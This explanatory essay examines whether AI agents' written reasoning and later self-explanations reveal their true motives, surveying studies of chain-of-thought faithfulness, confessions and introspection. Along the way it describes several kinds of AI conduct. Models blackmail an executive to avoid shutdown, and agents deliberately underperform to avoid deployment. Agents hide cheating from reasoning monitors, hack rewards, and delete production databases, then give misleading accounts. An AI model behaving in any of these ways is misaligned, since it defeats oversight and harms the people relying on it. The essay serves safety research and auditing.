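Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's written reasoning deserves more trust when the task is hard. If the model can't answer without working through intermediate steps, it has to write them down, and a reader can follow them. On easy tasks, its reasoning may be an afterthought because it has already computed the answer. Emmons and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to such tasks, and found that models struggled to hide reasoning they needed to reach an answer.

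Bürger and colleagues tested whether that is enough. One of their tasks was to choose among ten thyroid diagnoses from a patient's records. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning first. They then removed one fact, such as the patient's sex, and measured how often the model was still right. If p₁ is the share of correct answers with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then at least

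R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct answers depended on the fact. If a model is right half the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on the patient's sex. Its reasoning should then use the patient's sex in at least a fifth of the correct answers.

For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the actual figures were at least 19% for sex and 24% for a field in the records called "query on thyroxine". The reasoning almost never used either fact, even though the model could not have reached the diagnosis without reasoning. When Bürger and colleagues inserted the fact only after the answer had settled, it had about 7% of its usual effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence had therefore passed through the written steps without appearing in them, much like the nudges that Macar and colleagues found.

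The tasks were harmless, the models had at most 31 billion parameters, and the measure cannot identify which individual answers were affected. Bürger and colleagues still expect reasoning to be revealing if what an investigator is looking for takes many consecutive steps, as long as the text is legible and training has not pushed the model to disguise it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a related result on the MonitorBench benchmark, where reasoning revealed less when a planted cue mainly affected the final response than when it shaped the intermediate steps.

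The absence of a motive from the transcript is stronger evidence against some motives than others. To hide deliberately, the agent would probably have had to work out that the monitor read its logs, that the logs were long and that a cut-off would exclude them. If its reasoning contains none of these steps, an elaborate plan to escape is less likely. But a tendency towards the quickest fix could have influenced the same text without leaving a trace.

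### When training shapes the text

Developers can also make reasoning less informative by training on it. In *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, researchers penalized agents in the training reward when a monitor found signs of cheating in their reasoning. A little of this pressure made the agents more capable and better behaved. Under too much, they still cheated at a significant rate, but their reasoning no longer revealed the intention. The paper recommends avoiding strong pressure on the reasoning, even if that means giving up some of the benefit.

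OpenAI later found that it had accidentally graded some of its models' reasoning. Its report on the incident, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the news would otherwise have caused about deploying those models.

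Training can have a similar effect even when it does not target the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) gave three open models tasks but rewarded them for something other than what they had been told to do. In the first task, they told the models to stay within a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. In the second, the models had to judge two equally good answers and received more reward for favouring the one by Gemini. In the third, the models had to write correct code but were rewarded for programs that passed some of the tests and failed others.

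By the end of training, the models followed the reward instead of the instructions 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these violations. On the first task, the models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that much. These rewards contradicted the instructions more directly than most real training flaws would, and the results for code varied widely between training runs. Even so, the same problem could arise in the monitor case. If training had rewarded the coding agent for passing poor tests, its reasoning might discuss only a working monitor even though "seeking the score" was the right explanation.

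Yan and Hewitt also found a partial remedy. They had another model examine samples from training, describe what the reward seemed to favour, and put that description in the prompt. Models trained this way wrote about the reward much more openly, with lines such as "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

Davies and Bearman's survey of disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind indicates that newer models' reasoning has become harder to rely on.

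### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" experiments, published in 2025, are the best-known case of models writing down an alarming motive. Anthropic gave a model control of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Key lessons from Anthropic's 'agentic misalignment' study* reports misaligned behaviour across 16 major models, including Anthropic's own and those of OpenAI, Google and Meta.

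In the main version, Anthropic reported blackmail in 96% of runs for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. The scenario made blackmail unusually attractive. In the adaptation that Macar and colleagues used, the model, called Alex, starts work at 4:53 p.m. and faces deletion at 5 p.m. The executive, Kyle Johnson, is the only person who can stop the deletion, because everyone else in charge is in meetings. The company intends to replace Alex with a system that has different priorities, so deletion threatens Alex's goals as well as its existence. The prompt includes an instruction to consider what the situation implies "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals". *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites an experiment in which removing that instruction cut Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail rate from 86% to 18%.

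The models' written reasons look like a confession. Macar and colleagues quote lines such as "My primary goal is survival" and "Must prevent wipe at all costs". In other lines, the models note that Kyle is vulnerable because of the affair, or that less than seven minutes remain, and then plan to threaten him. Someone marking up such a transcript would find a goal stated before the decision and apparently connected to it. By the standards of the earlier table, self-preservation would look like the operative reason.

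Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider in its reasoning whether the situation was real or a test. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. This counts against the idea that it blackmailed because it thought it was playing a harmless game. But Anthropic sorted these runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed. A model already inclined to blackmail might have been more likely to call the situation real, and a statement about belief can be as unfaithful as any other part of the reasoning.

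### Resampling the sentences about survival

Macar and colleagues tested whether the lines about survival made a difference. They ran their version of the scenario on four open models (two Qwen models, a Nemotron model and DeepSeek-R1). Their procedure is based on the idea that a language model picks its words partly by chance, so any piece of reasoning is just one of many it might have written from the same prompt.

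1. Collect 20 pieces of reasoning from each model that end in blackmail. Split them into sentences and label each by its function, such as assessing the situation, spotting leverage over Kyle, making a plan or stating a wish to survive.
2. Choose a sentence. Keep everything before it, delete it and everything after it, and have the model continue from there 100 times.
3. Sort the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.
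4. Pick out the continuations where the new sentence means something different from the deleted one. Compare their outcomes with those that occur when the original sentence is in place.
5. Check whether the deleted idea comes back later in the reasoning. If it does, resample from that point too, and count how many rounds it takes for the idea to disappear.
6. Repeat the comparison using only continuations from which the idea is completely absent.

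The last two steps matter because models repeat themselves. If the engineer deletes "the long logs take most of the time" and the agent writes the same thing two sentences later, an unchanged outcome doesn't show whether the thought was important. Without these steps, every type of sentence seemed about equally important.

To compare the outcomes, Macar and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

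D = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a) / q(a)]

where p(a) is the share of runs that end in outcome a without the idea, and q(a) is the share with the original sentence in place. D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical, and grows as they move apart.

For sentences about survival, D was between about 0.001 and 0.003. If blackmail and no blackmail were the only outcomes, a drop in blackmail from 60% to 57% would give a D of about 0.002. The sentences about survival were also the easiest to remove and disappeared after one to four rounds. Sentences that made a plan mattered more. When Macar and colleagues inserted extra sentences about survival into the reasoning instead of removing them, the blackmail rate again hardly changed.

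Macar and colleagues also tried to discourage blackmail by adding sentences to the model's reasoning that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences written by hand or copied from other reasoning had little effect. Sentences the model had produced at that point, and that the researchers selected for their meaning, had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. An investigator who edits an agent's reasoning by hand and sees no change may therefore have learned only that the agent ignores text that doesn't fit.

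Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival work more like rationalisations than causes, and that the decision came from noticing the leverage and forming a plan. The first conclusion is well supported for the sentences themselves, since writing "My primary goal is survival" made almost no difference to what these models did.

It is less clear that survival was not the motive. Removing a sentence about a goal does not remove the goal. The emails about the 5 p.m. deletion were still in the prompt, and the model could respond to them whether or not it wrote that it wanted to survive. The procedure also keeps everything before the chosen sentence, including any earlier statements about survival. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and do not offer it as definitive evidence about self-preservation, because what happens inside the model may not match what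 it writes. They also did not test the Claude models behind Anthropic's most quoted results.

The greater effect of the planning sentences doesn't reveal the motive either. "The plan is to send an email to Kyle" commits the model to a course of action, so replacing it changes the outcome. The leverage explains how the model could threaten Kyle, but not what it wanted from him. Possible motives include a wish to keep pursuing its assigned goals, as the prompt encouraged, and a readiness to play the part the story seemed to call for. To choose between them, an investigator would have to change the threat or the instructions themselves.

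## Asking an agent for its reasons afterwards

The engineer can also ask the coding agent directly. After a week, though, "the coding agent" could refer to several things, and they do not all have the same information about the bug.

### Who answers the question

If the company saved the conversation, the engineer can add her question to the end. The model then receives everything it read and wrote during the job, followed by "Why did you do that?" When a language model writes a token, it uses a mechanism called attention to draw on the internal results it computed for earlier tokens. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (2026), Barak, Wu and colleagues point out that a model questioned this way could in principle reach reasoning it never put into words. They do not yet know how much this improves its answers. The advantage shrinks if the software dropped or summarised part of the run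 to save space.

The engineer could instead open a new conversation with the same model and paste in the transcript. This copy has the same parameters, but it has to work out from the text what the agent was probably after, just as the engineer does. It may be better than she is at guessing what tempts a model like itself, though experiments on whether models have special knowledge of themselves have given mixed results.

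A new conversation without the transcript contains nothing about the monitor. The model can still answer fluently in the first person, but it can only describe why an agent might skip long logs. If the company has upgraded its model during the week, the model that replies has different parameters from the one that did the job.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that genuine introspection is unlikely in any such answer, because a model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, with no information about how it reached its earlier output. That argument is strongest for the fresh copy, but the point about attention leaves some room for doubt in the continued conversation.

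### A procedure for questioning

An engineer can save a model's conversation as it stood at the end of the job and put each question to a separate copy, so that no question affects the answer to another. She couldn't do this with a human witness, who would remember the earlier questions.

1. Ask an open question, such as "What did you change in the monitor, and why?" Leave out any suggested motive and any hint of blame.
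2. List the rival explanations in random order, with "none of these" and "I can't tell" among them. Ask the agent to rank them and to cite the lines in the transcript that support its ranking.
3. Ask questions whose answers someone can check, such as "Would you have skipped the long logs if the monitor's coverage had been off limits?"
4. Repeat each question many times and in several wordings, and count the answers.
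5. Show the transcript to a different model and ask it the same questions about the agent.

The open question comes first because the answers may contain an explanation the engineer had not thought to list. The order matters even more if she has only one conversation and cannot copy it, because once the word "hiding" appears there, the model will have read it before giving any later answer.

Ranking makes answers easy to count, but the agent may just choose the label that sounds best. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), AI agents played a repeated game in which they could cooperate or defect. After deciding whether to apologise, each picked a reason from a fixed list that included remorse, repairing trust and strategic benefit. When an agent defected and then chose "repair trust", what the pair did next still varied considerably, so the label alone was a poor guide to what would happen. This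 is weak evidence about any one agent, because the result of a round depends on both players and each could see the other's stated reason.

In the third step, the engineer asks the agent to predict what it would have done in a different situation. If it skipped the logs to meet a two-second limit, it should say that it would have kept them under a ten-second limit, because the old monitor took nine seconds. The prediction may be wrong, but the engineer can test it by rerunning the job with the new limit. She can't test an explanation like "I overlooked the effect on monitoring" this way.

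Repetition is necessary because a single reply, like a single piece of reasoning, is one of many the model could have given. The last step uses a different model as a baseline for what any competent reader would conclude from the transcript.

### The coding agent under questioning

The numbers in this example are invented. The engineer asks the open question in 20 copies of the saved conversation. She then shows the transcript to another company's model 20 times and asks each time why the agent skipped the long logs. She records the main reason in each answer.

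| Main reason given | The agent, in its own conversation | Another model, reading the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| To meet the speed target | 14 | 13 |
| Long logs are mostly routine | 4 | 3 |
| A slip in the code | 2 | 3 |
| To keep its own logs from being read | 0 | 1 |

The agent named the speed target in 14 answers and the outside reader named it in 13. With samples this small, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three, so the agent's account adds almost nothing to the transcript. Both models probably relied on the same line, "The long logs take most of the time, so skip them." The speed target may well be the right explanation, but an engineer who treats the agent's answer as separate evidence from the transcript is counting the same evidence twice.

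The 14 out of 20 measures how often this model writes this answer when given this text. It doesn't mean there is a 70% chance that speed was the motive. She can also learn little from the zero in the bottom row, because an agent that had been hiding would have reason to leave that out, so she could see a zero either way.

A result would be more interesting if the agent often gave a reason that the reader almost never gave. Suppose the agent mentioned in 14 of its answers that a second program already checked the long logs, and the reader mentioned this in only one. The engineer could then look for that program, though the agent might have made it up.

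Researchers have made this kind of comparison on a larger scale by measuring whether a model's explanation helps someone else predict what it will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that the explanations of every model tested helped other models predict its behaviour, correcting between 11% and 36.5% of the predictions they would otherwise have got wrong. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such gain for the two models they tested, whether the predictor was a weak or a strong model. They suggest that the difference may come from the tasks. The models in the first study explained how they had classified entries in structured tables, while Karvonen and colleagues studied mistakes and odd behaviour on open-ended requests. The bug in the monitor is much more like the cases Karvonen and colleagues studied.

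### Leading questions and the wish to look good

Training on people's ratings can make a model more likely to agree with them, so an engineer who asks "Were you trying to avoid being monitored?" may get a confession because she seems to expect one. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured how often models admit to traits that nobody trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, did so on 17.5% to 20% of the questions about four traits, including inventing citations and promoting itself. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's confessions may have been accurate, since language models do invent citations without being trained to. Even so, a confession from one model can be much weaker evidence than the same confession from another.

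The engineer can test whether her own agent invents motives by asking about an action it never took, such as "Why did you delete the backup logs?" If the agent apologises and gives a motive, she should put less weight on the motives it gives for its real actions.

Training can also make a model less likely to admit to a behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) gave copies of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them further not to admit it. After the further training, they confessed less often when asked. A denial is therefore weak evidence unless the investigator knows something about how the developer trained the model to talk about itself.

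When agents explain themselves to angry customers, their answers can read like apologies. In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, the founder asked the agent why, and it replied, "I violated every principle I was given: I guessed instead of verifying." This reply lists the rules the agent broke. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the agent saying that it decided on the deletion by itself to fix a credential mismatch, which is more useful because an investigator can look for the mismatch in the transcript.

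In July 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a live company database during a code freeze. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent said it had "panicked" when the customer pressed it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that the agent also told the customer he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and got it back. The agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was easy to test. Its claim about panic is far harder to test, and there's no reason to trust it more.

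An agent can admit to an act and still describe its motive too favorably. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) scores separately whether the agent admits to a hidden wrongdoing and whether it presents its intent as benign, accidental, necessary or well-meaning. The coding agent's reply to the engineer would count as an admission, and also as a softened motive if the agent had in fact been hiding. But the judge in that evaluation reads a description of the wrongdoing and sometimes of the intent behind it. The engineer has no such description, so she can tell that the agent admitted the act but not whether it softened the motive.

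### Reports that change with the wording

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether models' self-reports stay the same when only the surrounding language changes. Four models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new complaint. Nobody told them the task was impossible. With each action, a model had to describe its current state in a few words and rate its strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

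In half of the main runs, the models could also use a tool described as resetting their "internal processing state" and relieving strain. The tool only returned a message that the reset was complete. In the other half, they had a neutral tool for checking the system's status. Szeider compared the strain rating when a model used a tool with the rating on its next action.

| Model | Change after the "reset" tool | Change after the neutral tool |
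|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

Opus 4.5, for example, went from "frustrated" with a rating of 5 to "cautiously optimistic" with a rating of 3, although its task was as hopeless as before. GPT-5.1 initially rated its strain at only about 2, which left less room for a fall. The models chose when to use the tools, so they may have used the reset when their strain was at a peak and about to drop anyway. The neutral tool partly controls for that, but Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it only about ten times each.

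Further runs tested the tool's description separately from the message it returned, and the description alone produced the full effect. Szeider then told the models that such language was cosmetic and that they should rate only their progress on the task. The ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still fell after a reset. Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too seldom to compare.

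Szeider suggests that the models may have written whatever suited a story about relief. Alternatively, he suggests, the description may have changed something inside them, as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain, in which case the reports were accurate. Either way, the ratings are useless as a sign of how the task is going.

The experiment concerned reports of strain. The second reading is much less plausible for reports of reasons. Strain can change between one action and the next, but the agent's reason for skipping the logs last week cannot change because of how the engineer phrases a question today. She can adapt the test by asking the question with and without an irrelevant sentence, such as "Our company is proud of its safety culture." If the agent says it acted for speed without the sentence and for safety with it, at least one of its answers is wrong or incomplete.

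### Rewarding honesty alone

Asking better questions has limited effect on a model that has learned to give pleasing answers, so developers have also tried to train models to report on themselves more truthfully. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model answers and is then asked for a separate report, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A second model scores the confession only for honesty. This score does not affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated can admit it without losing the reward it gained by cheating.

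Barak and colleagues use an example to show why this should favour honesty. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a hack, so hacking earns more reward on average. Suppose also that a false denial would fool the judge of the confession half the time. If the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, an admission may convince the judge more than half the time, and honesty then earns more reward on average.

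OpenAI tested this idea by training a model to write sentences of specified lengths, with a judge that was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required word count in brackets after each sentence, whatever the real count, and the judge often accepted this. An equally weak judge graded the confessions, but they became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

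During training, the judge has no independent record of what the model did and has to rely on the evidence in the report. OpenAI's final evaluation used tests designed to provoke particular kinds of misbehaviour. On average, a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained in this way broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. Because that is a share of all cases, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed must be higher. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for instance, it would have failed to confess about 22% of its misbehaviour. According to OpenAI, nearly all the failures to confess came from real confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model had not noticed.

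Barak and colleagues later compared models' reports before and after training. The reports were much the same when the model had behaved well. After misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to report that it had failed an objective, whereas the untrained one had often reported that it was unsure.

One test went against the trend, and it is the most relevant to motives. The model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. In most of the failed confessions, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it did this to stay under the limit. Confession training rewards a model mainly for comparing its answer with its instructions, which it can do thoroughly without explaining why it fell short. The coding agent might confess that its monitor no longer covers every agent without answering the engineer's question.

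Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a confession also doesn't help much when nobody knows what to ask about. When they gave confessions to a monitor looking for the influence of a hint or bias, it did worse in many cases than a monitor with the model's chain of thought. According to a comment on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a LessWrong post, an admission comes with evidence, but checking a model's report that everything is fine is as hard as checking the original work. Confession training may therefore work less well as models get better at predicting which false reports will pass.

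### Learning from checked causes

Karvonen and colleagues, in the Anthropic Fellows Program and at Anthropic, used experiments as the ground truth instead. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), collects 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, and an investigator model picks out unexpected behaviour. An investigating agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

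In one case, Gemma-3-27B described a function called randomNum(max, min), which adds "min" to a random whole number below "max". With the inputs 10 and 2 it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the names more than on the arithmetic.

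Karvonen and colleagues scored only claims about particular edits and did not assume that the written explanations were true, since many are probably wrong in part. A claim that an edit matters counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. They then trained two Qwen models to read their own transcripts and answer yes or no to such claims. These claims resemble the checkable questions in the engineer's procedure.

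Karvonen and colleagues gave models transcripts in which the user had offered an opinion and the model had agreed, then asked whether the answer would have been different without the opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always said no. After training, Qwen3-8B said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference and 9% of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B still rarely said yes and caught only 11% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference. Both also improved on new kinds of behaviour, where they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model judging their behaviour from the same transcripts. A different model trained on the same data did as well as the model it was predicting, so the gain seems to come from learning what the model tends to do rather than from introspection.

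The results were worse for the question people actually ask, "Why did you answer that?" Untrained models almost never named the user's opinion as a reason. After training on full explanations, the small model cited the opinion in 84% of the cases where it had mattered and in 82% of those where it had not. It had learned to give this answer without learning when it was true. The large model did better, at 61% and 31%. Opus 4.8, as the outside reader, cited the opinion every time. This matters when the engineer uses another model as her baseline, since that model can pick the most obvious cause and be wrong in the same way as the agent.

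Training on explanations also led models to give specific, confident accounts that were often wrong. These accounts misled the strongest of the models predicting the trained models' behaviour.

The method works only when someone can edit the cause of a behaviour in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues note that most of the behaviours they found, such as coding mistakes, were fairly simple compared with a model writing code to fool its grader. Investigating a simple case costs about a dollar or two, so the engineer could run the edits instead of interviewing the agent. She would most want a truthful account where no clean edit exists, for instance to learn whether the coding agent suspected that the whole job was a test. The data don't yet show whether training has made the agent's answers any better in those cases.

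## Whether a model knows its own reasons

The coding agent can report its reason honestly only if it knows what the reason was. It might be willing to tell the engineer why the monitor skips long logs but have no better way of finding out than she has.

### The test of privileged access

Introspection is knowledge of one's own states that does not come from evidence an outsider could use equally well. Philosophers call this advantage over outsiders privileged access. For example, someone who is bored in a meeting knows it without seeing her own face, while her colleagues have to judge from her expression.

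A self-report can be accurate without introspection. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) imagine an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can correctly say whether she has a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. The researchers therefore count a process as introspection only if it gives an AI system information about its internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, though it need not be perfectly reliable.

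Song and colleagues applied this standard to an earlier claim that a language model had introspected about its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The model had written a sentence about elephants and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at many temperatures. The models nearly always judged the temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever it really was. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from its sentence.

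The engineer's invented interview was a small version of this test, and the agent's answers hardly differed from those of an outside reader.

### How well people do

People often fail the same test. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people did not mention something that had demonstrably influenced their judgments. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a description of such a situation often gave the same explanations as the people who had been in it. They concluded that people tend to explain their behaviour using a general theory of why anyone would act that way.

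In the choice-blindness experiments, which Petter Johansson and Lars Hall began publishing in 2005, participants picked which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice, and many confabulated, sincerely giving made-up reasons for a choice they had not made. Some pointed to a feature that only the rejected face had.

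People report their reasons more accurately on some questions. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, cite research on how heavily people weigh the features of their options, such as price or size. The best result they know of is a correlation of about 0.8 between the weights people report and the weights inferred from their choices, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. An AI agent could therefore report some of its reasons poorly and others fairly well, as people do.

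### Predicting one's own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) directly tested language models for privileged access. The researchers asked a model about a prompt it had not yet answered, with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" The model had to reply without writing any reasoning first. They then ran the prompt and checked the model's prediction against its actual response. The models are old now, but later researchers still use the design.

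Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 70B on facts about its own behaviour and fine-tuned GPT-4o, a stronger model, on the same facts about Llama. On kinds of prompts that neither had seen in training, Llama predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time. When they swapped the roles, GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close the gap, and GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35%.

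Researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on a thousand answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no examples of GPT-4o describing the change. GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating facts it had learned about itself earlier.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model would work out its answer internally, then report the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, and could not predict the length of their response, the tone of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in their story. Rewriting a monitor takes many steps, so the engineer's agent would probably be bad at predicting its own actions too.

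The models also had no advantage over other models in predicting whether they themselves would abandon an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. This result comes closest to a question about motives, because a model that gives in to a user may be trying to please.

Another possible explanation for the successes is that a model predicts itself best because no other model is so similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for similarity across 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting point. They showed each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured which sentence it gave the higher probability. They then asked it which sentence was better English.

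If a model could consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match a very similar model's, but this did not happen. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, although the models did the task well by either measure. A second experiment, on which word comes next in a text, gave the same result. These models had no training in self-prediction, whereas Binder and colleagues' models had a great deal, so both sets of results can be correct. Song and colleagues also acknowledge that larger commercial models might have done better.

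### Describing a trained habit

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, such as making risky choices or writing insecure code, without naming it. When asked about themselves in new conversations that contained no examples, the models described their habits with some accuracy, in statements such as "The code I write is insecure". Song and colleagues suspect that the models' ordinary training text already linked insecure code with admissions of writing it. If so, the fine-tuning could have taught the habit and its description together, without the model having to examine itself.

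In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used an effect in which training a model on one narrow fault makes it broadly harmful. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, then on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect. At each stage they measured how harmful the models' responses were and asked the models to rate their own qualities, such as honesty and harmlessness. Across 15 models, the self-ratings and the measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

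The match between self-ratings and measured harmfulness was worst for the trivia models after the repair, when an auditor would most want it to be close. On a scale from 0 to 1, these models' harmfulness averaged 0.71 after the bad training and 0.43 after the repair. Their ratings of their own harmfulness fell much further, from 0.62 to 0.14, so an auditor who relied on them would have thought the repair had removed most of the harmfulness. Part of the gap may come from the measure, which counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt. Vaugrante and colleagues did not ask an outside model to predict the harmfulness, so their study cannot show whether the self-ratings came from introspection or from a good guess about what such training does.

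"Harmful" is a broad trait, and an engineer usually wants to know which consideration decided a particular act. Plunkett and colleagues came closer to this by training models to make choices with known weights. Suppose a character shopping for a flat gives natural light a weight of 80 and quiet a weight of 20, and each flat has a score from 0 to 1 for both features. A bright, noisy flat with 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet is worth

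80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.2 = 76

to this character. A dim, quiet one with 0.3 and 1.0 is worth 44, so the character takes the bright flat mostly because of the light.

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 such characters. "Macbeth" might choose flats and "Thor" refrigerators, and each had random weights for five features. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. They then used the models' further choices to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature when choosing for a character.

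| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model's reports | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The extra training also improved the models' reports about new characters whose preferences they had not been trained on. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model, close to the best human result.

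These reports describe the considerations that drove the models' choices, so they are the most encouraging evidence for anyone who wants to ask an agent for its reasons. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspect. Training a preference into a model may also train in a tendency to state it. Their study also doesn't compare the models with an outside observer who has the same information, since the untrained models had never seen the choices. An observer who has seen enough choices can estimate well how much weight a model gives each consideration, as the researchers did to check the reports.

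### Noticing a planted thought

Anthropic's researchers have looked for introspection by changing a model's internal activity and checking whether the model notices. In Lindsey (2025), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the experimenter first records a Claude model's activity while it reads, for example, text in capital letters, then subtracts its activity on a control text to get a pattern that represents "all caps". In an unrelated conversation, the experimenter tells the model that someone may inject "thoughts" into it, adds the pattern to its activity, and asks whether it notices an injected thought.

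After an injection, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes replied that it noticed something like loudness or shouting. The two best models, Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and identified the injected concept about 20% of the time when the injection was at the right depth and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to notice one. The model also reported the injection before it had written anything that could reveal the concept, so it was not inferring the injection from its own output. Lindsey warns that the model may still have confabulated the rest of what it wrote, such as its description of the thought as "overly intense".

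Another of these experiments is closer to the engineer's question because it concerns something the model has already done. The experimenter inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's output and then asked the model about it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When the experimenter also injected the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to write it. It seems to have checked its earlier activity to decide whether the word was intentional. This is some evidence that the coding agent, if questioned in its original conversation, could draw on reasoning it never wrote down. The experiment also resembles choice blindness, because the model claimed a choice it had not made.

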